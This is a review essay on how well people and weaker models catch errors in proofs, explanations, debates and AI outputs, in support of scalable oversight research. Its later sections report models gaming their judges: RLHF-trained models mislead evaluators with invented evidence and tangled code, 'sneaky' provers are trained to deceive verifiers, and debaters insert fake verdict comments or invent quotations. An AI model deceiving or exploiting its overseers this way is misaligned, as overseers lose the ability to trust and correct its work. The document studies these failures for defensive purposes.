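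These are self-reports by editors and referees, mostly from highly ranked journals, and the eye-movement study suggests that self-reports may not match what people do. But people have little reason to exaggerate how much they skip, so their admissions of skipping are probably reliable.

### Errors in published papers

If referees skip so much, some errors should get through. Lamport, who proposed writing proofs as numbered hierarchies, tried to estimate how many in *Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers* (2022). He used reviews by George Bergman, an algebraist who read published papers unusually carefully for *Mathematical Reviews*. Lamport counted 17 of Bergman's first 51 reviews, and 28 of all 84, that reported serious errors, one-third in both cases.

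A serious error here means a false statement, in a proof or a result, that the author believed and could not easily correct. Incorrect theorems were less common, appearing in eight of the first 51 papers and 11 of the 84 (13%). Two of the eight incorrect theorems were wrong because they relied on other papers in which Bergman had found errors. Lamport had said in several talks that a third of published papers contained incorrect theorems, but he corrected this in *Errors in Proofs* (2019).

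Lamport calls the data meager. They come from one reviewer in one field, and the papers were not a random sample. Lamport also had to judge which mistakes were serious, and takes some reassurance from having counted 17 in the first 51 reviews on two occasions about 25 years apart. But in the second count, Lamport classified a borderline case as "not an error" in order to get the same total, so the agreement is partly a result of that choice. Counting the case as an error would have raised the total only to 18.

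The figures don't give a catch rate for referees either, because nobody counted the flawed papers that referees stopped. They do show that errors in published proofs were common in at least one widely read area of mathematics. Greiffenhagen's interviewees said that people usually discover such errors later, when they try to use a result, and that it is often the author who finds them.

### Lamport's structured proofs

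Lamport's remedy is to make the writer give a reason for every step. The following is a simplified example of the layout, using the theorem from Selden and Selden's study:

1. Suppose that 3 divides $n^2$ but does not divide $n$. This leads to a contradiction.
   - 1.1. For some integer $k$, either $n = 3k+1$ or $n = 3k+2$. *Reason: by step 1, dividing $n$ by 3 leaves a remainder.*
   - 1.2. If $n = 3k+1$, then $n^2 = 3(3k^2+2k)+1$. *Reason: algebra.*
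   - 1.3. If $n = 3k+2$, then $n^2 = 3(3k^2+4k+1)+1$. *Reason: algebra.*
   - 1.4. Either way, 3 does not divide $n^2$, which contradicts step 1. *Reason: steps 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3.*
2. Therefore, if 3 divides $n^2$, it divides $n$. *Reason: step 1.*

A reader can get the outline from steps 1 and 2 and go down a level to check any part of it. If a step still isn't obvious, the writer can add another level below it.

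In this layout, the backward argument would suppose that 3 divides $n^2$ and then state that $n = 3m$. The second step needs a reason, and the only adequate one is the theorem itself. An honest writer would probably notice this. A writer who didn't notice, or who wanted to hide the problem, could cite "step 1", and the proof would look complete. The reader would know which inference to question but would still have to see that it fails.

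Lamport's error data do not test this method, because they don't compare structured proofs with ordinary ones.

### Do structured proofs help readers?

The closest experiment tested a different layout that is also called a structured proof. The mathematician Uri Leron proposed it in 1983 to help students understand proofs. It begins with a summary of the main ideas. A second level explains how to carry them out, and further levels give the details. In *Comprehending Structured Proofs* (2014), Fuller, Weber and colleagues compared this layout with ordinary linear proofs. They recruited 300 mathematics students from 50 highly ranked US departments. Each student read one of two proofs online, in one of the two formats, and then answered questions without looking back at the proof.

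| Question | Linear | Structured |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a good summary (calculus proof) | 63% | 76% |
| Choose a good summary (proof about primes) | 67% | 74% |
| Explain why steps follow (calculus proof, average of two questions) | 85% | 84% |
| Explain why a step follows (proof about primes) | 54% | 40% |
| Apply a proof to an example | 91% | 63% |

Only the first and last differences were statistically significant. The structured format helped students recognize the main idea of the calculus proof but made it harder for them to apply a proof to an example. The questions about why steps follow are the most relevant to oversight, and the structured format showed no benefit on them.

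In separate interviews, 14 of 18 students complained that the structured proofs jumped around. They had to remember a claim from one level while looking for its justification in another. Lamport's layout may cause less trouble, because it puts the details of a step directly below it. The students were also new to the format. For both reasons, the experiment is weak evidence against Lamport's method. It also provides little evidence about error-catching in general, since both proofs were correct and nobody had to look for a flaw.

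### Training people to explain each line

Hodds and colleagues changed how students read a proof but did not change the proof itself. An earlier study by two of them and a colleague had given them reason to doubt that better presentation would be enough. In that study, students who used a computer version of a proof with highlighting, arrows and spoken explanations retained less than those who read the plain text. The researchers suspected that the ready-made explanations had discouraged students from producing their own.

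Their training took 15 to 20 minutes. It taught students to identify the key idea in each line and explain it using earlier lines or what they already knew. The researchers tested it in three randomized experiments:

| Setting | Students analyzed | Comprehension score with training | Without training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual sessions | 76 | 18.2 out of 28 | 14.2 out of 28 |
| Eye-tracking sessions | 28 | 7.6 out of 10 | 5.6 out of 10 |
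| Lectures | 107 | 0.41 standard deviations higher | – |

In the first experiment, the difference was 0.95 standard deviations, and trained students gave 11.5 real explanations compared with 5.8 for the others. In the second, trained students moved their eyes between lines more often, as Inglis and Alcock's mathematicians had done. The effect was smaller in ordinary lectures, but most of it remained 20 days later, at 0.35 standard deviations.

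This is much better evidence than the results for structured proofs, but it also concerns the comprehension of correct proofs. Hodds and colleagues think that students miss logical errors because they don't read thoroughly enough. If so, the training should also help them catch more errors. But it could make them catch fewer, because someone who has learned to find a reason for every line may invent one for a false line, much as the model in LeanSide silently repaired students' mistakes when it translated their proofs. To find out, researchers would need to give trained and untrained readers a mixture of sound and flawed proofs.

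### From short human proofs to long AI-written ones

The test arguments in the validation studies were only a few lines long, and people could read each one several times. Greiffenhagen's interviews suggest that experts stop reading every line when a paper reaches a few dozen pages, so the mathematicians, who did well on clear mistakes in these studies, would probably do worse with a long AI-written proof. The students' exact catch rates don't carry over to AI oversight at all, because they depend on three arguments about divisibility by 3. But overseers will likely struggle, as the students did, to notice when a fluent argument proves the wrong thing, because they often won't be able to prove the claim themselves.

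Some shortcuts that work for referees may fail with AI. Referees can reasonably skip plausible steps if competent authors usually get routine steps right, but a model may make its mistakes in different places. A change in the level of detail can show where a human author was unsure, while a model may write just as smoothly when it is wrong. Human authors also risk their reputations and know that others may try to build on their results. An overseer could still track how reliable a model has been on each kind of problem, as referees informally do with authors. This would be less useful if the model had learned to produce arguments that reviewers tend to accept.

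One advantage AI has over a human author is that it can answer questions about a gap immediately and as often as the overseer likes. Katz's emails show how valuable persistent questions can be. His questions worked because he could tell when an answer was inadequate, and because Wiles recognized and admitted the problem.

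## Experiments on judging prose explanations and debates

Unlike referees, who usually know the field of the papers they check, people who ask a chatbot a factual question often know little about the subject. The answer typically comes with a paragraph or two of confident prose. Researchers have measured how often people in this position reject wrong answers, and what helps them do it.

### Explanations of a single answer

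Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 crowdworkers to judge claims that other people had written to be hard to check. Each person judged 20 claims, half of them true. One group saw only the claims. The other groups also saw either ten paragraphs from Wikipedia, a ChatGPT explanation of why the claim was true or false, both, or two ChatGPT explanations that argued for and against the claim. The single explanations gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims.

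| What people saw | Correct when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Correct when ChatGPT's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia | 79% | 54% |
| One explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Wikipedia and one explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people who read one explanation were as accurate as people with Wikipedia (74% and 73%), and took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But they caught only 35% of ChatGPT's mistakes, and did worse on those claims than people with no help. When they caught a mistake, it was often because the explanation contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT said it was false that the judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but then gave a place of death in Massachusetts and a cemetery in New York.

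Explanations on both sides raised the catch rate to 56%, but also raised the false alarm rate from 13% to 27%. The $d'$ for these rates is about 0.74 with one explanation and 0.76 with two. The second explanation therefore made people much less likely to agree with ChatGPT's verdict, but hardly any better at telling when it was right. With only 16 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement.

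Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of explanations and source links separately in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Each of their 308 participants answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional AI system that was right half the time.

| What came with the system's answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.8% | 32.8% |
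| Explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% |
| Links | 31.8% | 26.6% |
| Explanation and links | 23.1% | 20.1% |

The catch rates are low partly because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so wrong answers tended to sound more likely than right ones. The differences between the rows are more informative. An explanation made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. Links on their own raised the catch rate by 10 percentage points, and people rejected wrong answers more often than right ones only when they had links.

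Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. When people opened one, they caught 37% of the wrong answers, compared with 24% when they had links but didn't open any. People chose whether to click, so some of this difference may reflect how careful they were.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, a share of about half. People rejected 30% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and accepted about 70%, even though the evidence against them was on the screen. They rejected 17% of the wrong answers with consistent explanations. The questions also differed, so the contradictions may not account for the whole gap.

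### Persuasive arguments for wrong answers

In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) tested whether people resist bad arguments about subjects they already understand. They used common-sense questions, such as where someone without a car might listen to the radio in private. The researchers took a right and a wrong answer to each of 100 questions and had GPT-4o write arguments for and against each answer. People then rated how plausible the answers were on a scale from 1 to 5.

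An argument for a wrong answer raised its rating by about 0.46 points. An argument for a right answer lowered its rating by about 0.35, perhaps because defending something obvious makes people wonder whether it is in doubt. On average, people rated right answers 1.85 points higher than wrong ones without arguments, about 1.0 higher when each answer came with an argument in its favor, and 1.2 higher when it came with arguments on both sides. The ratings without arguments came from different people in an earlier study, which makes the comparison less exact.

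In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) asked 205 people how much they trusted a model's answers to 40 exam-style questions. Thirty of the answers were wrong, and the model had written a plausible explanation for each of those. When people gave the explanation as the reason for their rating, they trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones (4.53 and 4.59 out of 7). This comparison probably exaggerates the problem, because people who recognized an error from their own knowledge would have given that knowledge as their reason. Across all the ratings, people trusted wrong answers about 0.4 points less than right ones.

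Question difficulty mattered more. On easy questions, average trust was 3.69 for wrong answers and 4.98 for right ones. On hard questions, people trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones. This is discouraging for scalable oversight, but a trust rating doesn't show whether someone would have accepted the answer, so the experiment gives no catch rate.

Some of the explanations used equations or proofs, which no machine had checked. In mathematics, people trusted these about as much as citations and statistics. Fan and colleagues also ranked combinations of styles by how much people trusted wrong answers compared with right ones. All ten combinations at the bottom of the ranking, where people trusted wrong answers least relative to right ones, used equations or proofs, but so did five of the ten at the top. Formal notation within prose therefore had no consistent effect on misplaced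 trust.

Being able to talk to the model may not help either. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. The models could substantially raise or lower belief, and arguing for the truth gave no consistent advantage. People rated the model as more informative and collaborative when it promoted the theory than when it argued against it. A later correction did reverse the effect on belief.

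### Judging one step at a time

In the single-step experiment at the research organization Ought, Saunders and others (2020) used arguments about film reviews. One expert read a review and made a claim that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as that the film takes a progressive view of gender relations. The expert then supported the claim with several subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations that might undermine each step.

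The judges never saw the review. Some saw the main claim and its subclaims, and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim and estimated how likely it was, given the quotations. The method rejected a claim if any step seemed too weak. The researchers analyzed 49 arguments with an average of about four steps, and at least four people judged each step.

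Because judges disagreed so much about individual steps, the results depended heavily on how the researchers combined their estimates and how high a score they required:

| Estimate used for each step | Score required | False claims rejected | True claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly the lowest | 23% | 24 of 25 | 14 of 24 |
| Lower than about three-quarters of them | 50% | 16 of 25 | 12 of 24 |
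| The median | 75% | 21 of 25 | 18 of 24 |

The researchers found the setting in the first row by searching after they had seen the data, and it still rejected more than half of the true claims. With the other two settings, the method was only slightly more likely to reject a false claim than a true one. The judgments of individual steps did contain some information, because people who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. But the experiment could not show whether splitting the argument into subclaims worked better than giving people the main claim with a few quotations.

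Some rejections of true claims were not strictly false alarms, because a judge is right to reject a bad argument even when its claim is true. In eight of the 12 cases in the second row, the expert's mistakes contributed substantially to the rejection, for example by leaving the claim without clear evidence.

False claims also got through mainly because of missing evidence, which Ought found that judges had failed to notice in eight of nine such cases. One argument claimed that a reviewer was glad a film's *political* message was spreading despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film had a political message and that the reviewer was excited about its spread, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges missed this gap, and the second expert couldn't point it out because the rules allowed only quotations as rebuttals and no sentence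 in the review stated what was missing.

### Quotations that a program can check

Debate gives the overseer someone who can explain what is wrong with an argument. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of earlier experiments as mixed. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates about a long text did not help people answer questions about it. Michael and colleagues then found that debate between humans worked better than consultancy when the debaters could read the text and the judge could not. Khan and colleagues (2024) showed that debates between AI systems could also help in this situation, especially when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive.

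In these last two experiments, the judge could see parts of the hidden text through the debaters' quotations. Khan and colleagues had a program compare each quotation with the text and mark it as verified if the words matched. This check adds a small formal element to a prose argument because it follows an exact rule. A judge can rely on the result without trusting the debater or knowing the text.

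The program doesn't check whether the quotation supports the claim. One false claim in Ought's experiment was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations, which called the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats", were genuine. But the reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, which was clear only from remarks elsewhere in the review. The judge of a debate has to rely on the opponent for such context, much as the user of a proof assistant has to check that a formal statement matches the intended claim.

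Many questions have no text that settles the answer. Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weaker models as judges and found that, when nothing was hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. This is consistent with verified quotations being important but doesn't show that they were, because a hidden text also gives the debaters facts that the judge lacks.

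Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, object that withholding a text from judges doesn't imitate a gap in ability well, since a judge who has all the facts can still fall for reasoning they can't follow. They tested a cooperative alternative to debate in which two models look for the exact point on which they disagree and may change their minds. On expert-level questions, judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with debate. But the judges were models, and the researchers assumed that the models giving advice were generally honest.

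### Debates about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 skeptics. The participants judged factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks filter less well than surgical ones, before and after a debate or a consultancy. Two copies of GPT-4o were the debaters, and one was the consultant. Each exchange lasted three rounds, and the participant could ask questions. The models had reference sources they could cite.

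Across 448 debates, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. Across 448 consultancies, it fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. The small change in consultancy hides a large shift in the kinds of mistakes people made, which can be worked out from the researchers' breakdown:

| | Before the consultancy | After the consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreed with a wrong consultant | 140 of 230 (61%) | 86 of 230 (37%) |
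| Disagreed with a right consultant | 83 of 218 (38%) | 35 of 218 (16%) |

The consultant persuaded people whether or not it was right. Many judges started with the correct answer and gave it up, even though they could ask questions. Consultancy's final catch rate of 37% is close to the 35% that Si and colleagues found for single explanations, using different claims and a different model. Debate had a catch rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 30%. Compared with consultancy, it raised the catch rate much more than the false alarm rate.

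Debate raised accuracy by 7 percentage points among both mainstream judges and skeptics. Consultancy lowered accuracy by about 7 points among mainstream judges but raised it by 5 among skeptics. The advantage of debate over consultancy was large and statistically significant for mainstream judges, but small and not significant for skeptics.

### Judges who start from a false belief

Carro and colleagues chose less familiar topics and arranged for about half of their participants to start with a false belief about the topic. For example, a supersonic plane that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight, but someone who thinks that supersonic airliners never existed is likely to believe it was on a test flight. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement of this kind, then read a debate and chose again. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns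 of up to 100 words. The consultant was a single copy of the same model.

The researchers analyzed 507 human judgments from five experiments. They also used the individual answers of people who had read debates to calculate what groups would have decided by voting.

| Method | Correct before | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, with a final question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% |
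| Debate, then discussion with other people | 52.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two models | 50.5% | 57.1% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvements for ordinary debate and both kinds of voting were statistically significant (p = 0.028 for each). Because so many participants began with a false belief, the 41.3% accuracy without help doesn't show how an ordinary group would have done. The 57.6% accuracy after reading a debate is still low, since random guessing would give 50%.

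The evidence for ordinary debate is also weaker than the p-value suggests. The percentages imply about 92 participants, too few to reliably distinguish 57.6% from the 50% expected from guessing. This group happened to start 10 percentage points lower than the consultancy group, so part of its gain may have been a return toward 50%. The final difference of about 9 points between debate and consultancy could also be due to chance. The case for debate is stronger when the sample includes the people who read a debate before discussing it with others. About 61% of this larger group answered correctly after reading, which is clearly better than guessing.

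Discussion did not improve accuracy in the human discussion groups, which was 63.0% after the debate and 62.2% after the discussion. Voting was more accurate than most individuals, probably because some of their mistakes canceled out. Weighted voting was only slightly more accurate than a simple majority, with 47 correct decisions out of 72 compared with 45.

People's confidence was some guide to their accuracy. Among those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 after a debate, 74% were right. An overseer could use confidence ratings to decide which cases need a second opinion, but about one in four of the confident judgments they accepted would still be wrong.

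Models were less consistent judges than people. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. The benefits for human judges therefore may not carry over when a weaker model replaces the human overseer.

### The missing formal comparison

These experiments show that people often accept wrong answers defended in prose, and that an opponent can help. None of the researchers ran the same debates in formal terms, so the results don't show whether people would have caught more errors that way. A formal version would be hard to make for most of the topics they used, because there is no agreed formal language for the history of supersonic flight or for what a film reviewer meant.

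Researchers could run a fairer test in mathematics and software. One group could read two models arguing in prose about whether a program meets a stated requirement. Another could see the same dispute with the requirement written as a formal specification and every step checked by machine, leaving people to judge only whether the specification matches the requirement. The test would need to include both programs with faulty steps and specifications that misstate the requirement, because the formal version should catch all the faulty steps but might make the incorrect specifications harder to notice.

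## Experiments with models trained to convince or to be checked

Few of the experiments so far trained the model that wrote the argument to convince its readers, though developers often train models this way. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, receives a score for each and gradually shifts toward the kinds that score well. If the score comes from a judge who makes mistakes, the model may learn to exploit those mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking.

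### Training on human approval

A common training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate some of a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the main model trains on the predictions. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people could check a model's work before and after RLHF.

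The study used two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and defended its choice in prose. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a Python program for a difficult problem, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge whether it was correct. They could run the program on their own test cases. The evaluators did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

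For the questions, Wen and colleagues trained the model once on predicted ratings of similar arguments and once on the general preferences of chatbot users. They had too few ratings of programs to do the same, so they imitated a hurried reviewer. Evaluators in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark, which had about 34 tests per problem.

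| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs accepted | All verdicts that were wrong | Rise in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 6.0 points |
| Questions, general preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | 14.3 points |

Training barely improved the models at either task, but the share of their errors that people caught fell from 59% to 35% and from 53% to 30% on the questions, and from 70% to 52% on the programs.

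For programs, the evaluators' approval rate and error rate rose by almost the same amount. Since the share of correct programs barely changed, nearly all of the extra approvals must have gone to incorrect programs. The evaluators became worse at telling correct programs from incorrect ones, which is more serious than a general increase in trust. This happened even though they spent slightly longer on each program, 558 seconds compared with 540 before the model was trained.

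The rate of wrongly accepted outputs rose by about 24 percentage points for prose and 18 for code. Relative to the starting rates, however, the increase was no smaller for code (62%) than for the two prose results (59% and 50%). The comparison can't show which form resists persuasion better, because the evaluators, time limits and rewards all differed. The evidence for code is also weaker. Nine of the ten programmers made more mistakes after the model was trained, but with so few people the result is only just significant (p = 0.049, versus 0.003 for each prose result).

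In prose, the trained model invented more convincing evidence, such as plausible statistics, and selected passages that seemed to support a wrong answer. Its arguments also became more consistent. Before training, it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made the error easy to see. Readers of ChatGPT's explanations had often caught mistakes by noticing such contradictions, so this kind of training can remove one of the main clues people use.

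The programs changed in three ways:

- Wrong programs often passed all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote. Before training, they typically failed the first one.
- The code had fewer separate functions and more complicated branching, so evaluators relied more on tests and less on understanding the program.
- It contained fewer of the mistakes that programmers look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

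In one case, the program written before training passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, while the one written after training passed only 26.8%. The earlier program's central check was in a separate short function, where evaluators could easily find the mistake. The later program had tangled, nested loops and conditions, and it passed every test the evaluators tried.

These programs still failed the full set of tests, so running code remained a good way to expose errors, but the evaluators chose too few inputs or the wrong ones. The reward counted only two simple tests, which may have given the model this loophole. Wen and colleagues defend the reward by noting that its correlation with the evaluators' verdicts (0.59) was almost as high as the correlation between different evaluators' verdicts (0.63). A model trained on real approval might well find the same loophole, but this experiment simulated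 the approval of programs.

As a check, the researchers also trained models on true correctness, rewarding a program only if it passed every test. These models got better at the tasks, and people's acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused most of the harm. The models were small and are now outdated, so the exact rates probably don't apply to current systems.

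### The cost of training only for correct answers

In Wen and colleagues' check, the reward for correct answers did not depend on the explanations, which then generally failed to convince people. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, found a similar problem with grade-school mathematics. A model trained only to reach the right answer began to solve each problem in several ways at once, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible.

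OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people given at most 45 seconds per solution made nearly twice as many errors judging solutions from a heavily trained model as judging those from a less heavily trained one. Legibility, meaning how easily a reader can follow and check a model's reasoning, fell most on problems the model couldn't reliably solve, where an overseer most needs to be able to check the solution.

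### Training solutions to be checkable

Kirchner and colleagues tried to preserve legibility by training a large model, the prover, against a much smaller one, the verifier. The prover plays two roles. In the helpful role, it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the deceptive role, which the researchers call "sneaky", it should write convincing solutions with wrong answers. Training alternates between the two models:

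1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using a mixture from the starting model and earlier provers.
2. The prover practices both roles on other problems, with the verifier held fixed.
3. The new solutions, including those that fooled the verifier, join the verifier's training material for the next round.

Both models start each round from their original state, so only the training material carries over. A trick that worked in one round becomes an example for the verifier in the next, and the deceptive prover has to find another.

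For each solution, let $V'$ be the verifier's score minus the average score of the prover's other attempts at the same problem in the same role. The reward that worked best was

$$R=\begin{cases}V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and the answer fits the role,}\\ -V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and the answer does not fit the role,}\\ -1 & \text{if } V'\leq 0.\end{cases}$$

An answer fits the helpful role if it is right and the deceptive role if it is wrong. Suppose the verifier gives four solutions scores of 5, 3, 1 and −1, with an average of 2. In the helpful role, the first solution earns a reward of 3 if it is correct and −3 if it is wrong, while the last two earn −1 either way. A convincing mistake can therefore earn the helpful prover a lower reward than an unconvincing one.

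Over the rounds, the flaws in the deceptive solutions became more isolated. In one late example, two flatmates share the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, using paint that costs $50 a gallon and covers 400 square feet. They need 2.875 gallons, so they buy three and pay $75 each. The deceptive solution gives 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25, which rounds up to four gallons, or $100 each. The division is the only error. A reader with a calculator would catch it at once, but one who checks only whether the steps sound sensible could miss it.

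Most of the successful training used a verifier with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. A verifier ten times smaller led to unstable training and poor solutions. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become harder to fool, and the solutions were hard to read.

### What people could check

For the main human experiment, Kirchner and colleagues recruited 75 contractors and excluded four who did no better than chance. They collected 15,983 judgments under the 45-second limit, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. The contractors could not use a calculator or scratch paper. They judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly as the models' training progressed.

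By the end of training, people judged the model's solutions about as accurately as they had judged the starting model's, and the trained model solved many more problems. The training recovered legibility that had been lost at an earlier stage but did not raise it above the starting level. This is good evidence that a small verifier can substitute for human readers on short arithmetic problems, but weaker evidence for overseers with enough time to redo the arithmetic.

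The evidence about deliberate deception is much weaker. Kirchner and colleagues report that people became worse at judging the deceptive prover's solutions over the rounds, but this comes from a pilot study with ten people, who had one minute for each solution. They saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected the results. The researchers call the study potentially flawed. The wrong solutions in the main experiment were the helpful prover's honest mistakes, so that experiment doesn't show how often people would catch a model that was trying to fool them.

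The checkable model was also less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, solving about 60% of the problems compared with about 80%. The researchers call this loss the legibility tax. OpenAI says the checkable model improved half as much as the other model, which would put the starting model at about 40%.

### Separating the solver from the explainer

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could find the answer and another could rewrite the first model's work as a readable proof. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, built a version of this. They trained a solver only for correct answers, then froze it. A second model, the translator, learned to rewrite the solver's solutions in a form that a small verifier could check, without changing the final answer. In its deceptive role, the translator received the right answer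 and had to argue for a wrong one.

On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%, so the accuracy loss had almost disappeared. A single model trained similarly to Kirchner and colleagues' prover was right only 22.3% of the time, but this comparison may exaggerate the benefit. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the single model had no chance to reason before writing its proof, which could have been another main cause of its low score.

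The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. Kim and Lee call this faithfulness, but this measure covers only the final answers, not the reasoning behind them.

The translator has to present the solver's answer even when it is wrong. Kim and Lee's training therefore penalizes the translator for making wrong answers look convincing. The penalty can be applied only because the right answers are available during training. On new problems, the translator has to recognize or reproduce the signs of a mistake without the right answers.

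Kim and Lee observed that the translated solutions became shorter and more structured. No people took part in the experiment, so it did not measure whether readers caught more errors.

### Training through debate

Another way to protect a judge is to reward a second model for finding faults, as in debate. Earlier attempts to train debaters had not significantly improved judges' accuracy, but *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first success. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) proved in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that a few of the judge's verdicts being wrong can still lead to a large error in what a model learns.

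Two research groups tested this kind of training on mathematics in 2026, both with weaker language models as judges. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), who ran one of the experiments, describe the other, by Wells and others, as a mixed result in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In the Wells experiment, the model that wrote the solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to persuade the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues point out that the starting model could already solve most of the problems in that experiment, so they chose harder ones for their own.

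In their own experiment, the researchers trained a single model to write solutions and to criticize them. A weaker, fixed judge read each solution and critique eight times, voting each time on whether the final answer was right. For example, if six of the eight votes favored the solution, the model received a reward of 0.75 for the solution and 0.25 for the critique. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results.

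Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge by inserting comments that imitated the judge's verdict or a critic's voice. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's reviews shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed about equally accurate for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. The two-point gain is modest, but accuracy also held up during further training. This matters on tasks without known answers, where developers can't tell when to stop training.

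The critic could also exploit the judge. In early trials, its critiques grew longer, and it won almost every debate whether or not the solution was right. The researchers prevented this by limiting critiques to 50 to 150 words, but such a limit can also cut short a useful explanation of a subtle error. When they weakened the judge further, the critic often invented quotations from the solution. A program could catch these, as in the earlier debates with verified quotations.

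Kenton and colleagues also tried a structured format without a critic, asking the model to write numbered steps of limited length. Accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and then fell quickly. They suspect that the format diverted the model's effort from the mathematics. The numbered steps also did not stop the model from exploiting its judge.

### Critics for code and machine-checkable proofs

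Elasky and colleagues tested whether debate improves a judge's verdicts for use as rewards, though they did not train their models. On programming problems and logic puzzles, adding a critic helped in three of five pairings of debaters and judges. In those three, the share of wrong answers that judges endorsed fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while judges rejected right answers about as often as they did without a critic. A single critique provided nearly all of the benefit.

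In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers. The judges also checked less themselves once they had a critique to read, and tended to summarize its objections without testing them. With only five pairings, the researchers can't separate these explanations from general differences in ability. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a later account that adds a mathematics test, concludes that debate helps only if the judge is above a certain level of ability.

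The research group Arcadia Alignment compared code with formal proofs in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026). Instead of training a model, the researchers generated many solutions to each problem and selected those that a weak model judge rated highest. Like training, selecting from a larger number of solutions can find better ones, but also ones that happen to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

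On programming problems, stronger selection made solutions more appealing to the judge but less often correct. Adding a critic reduced exploitation of the judge for both programs and proofs written in Lean. When the author could also reply to the critic, accuracy improved further on programs but fell on Lean proofs. The main experiment covered only 28 problems across code, Lean and visual puzzles, so this difference between programs and Lean proofs is tentative.

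The proofs were in a formal language, but a language model, rather than Lean's kernel, scored them. An argument that a machine could check is still open to this kind of exploitation if the verdict depends on a reader's impression.

### What optimization does to each form

In both prose and code, training for approval removed the signs that people had used to find errors. This limits how far the catch rates from earlier experiments apply to models trained this way. An argument map or a set of numbered steps might help people less once a model has learned which gaps people overlook.

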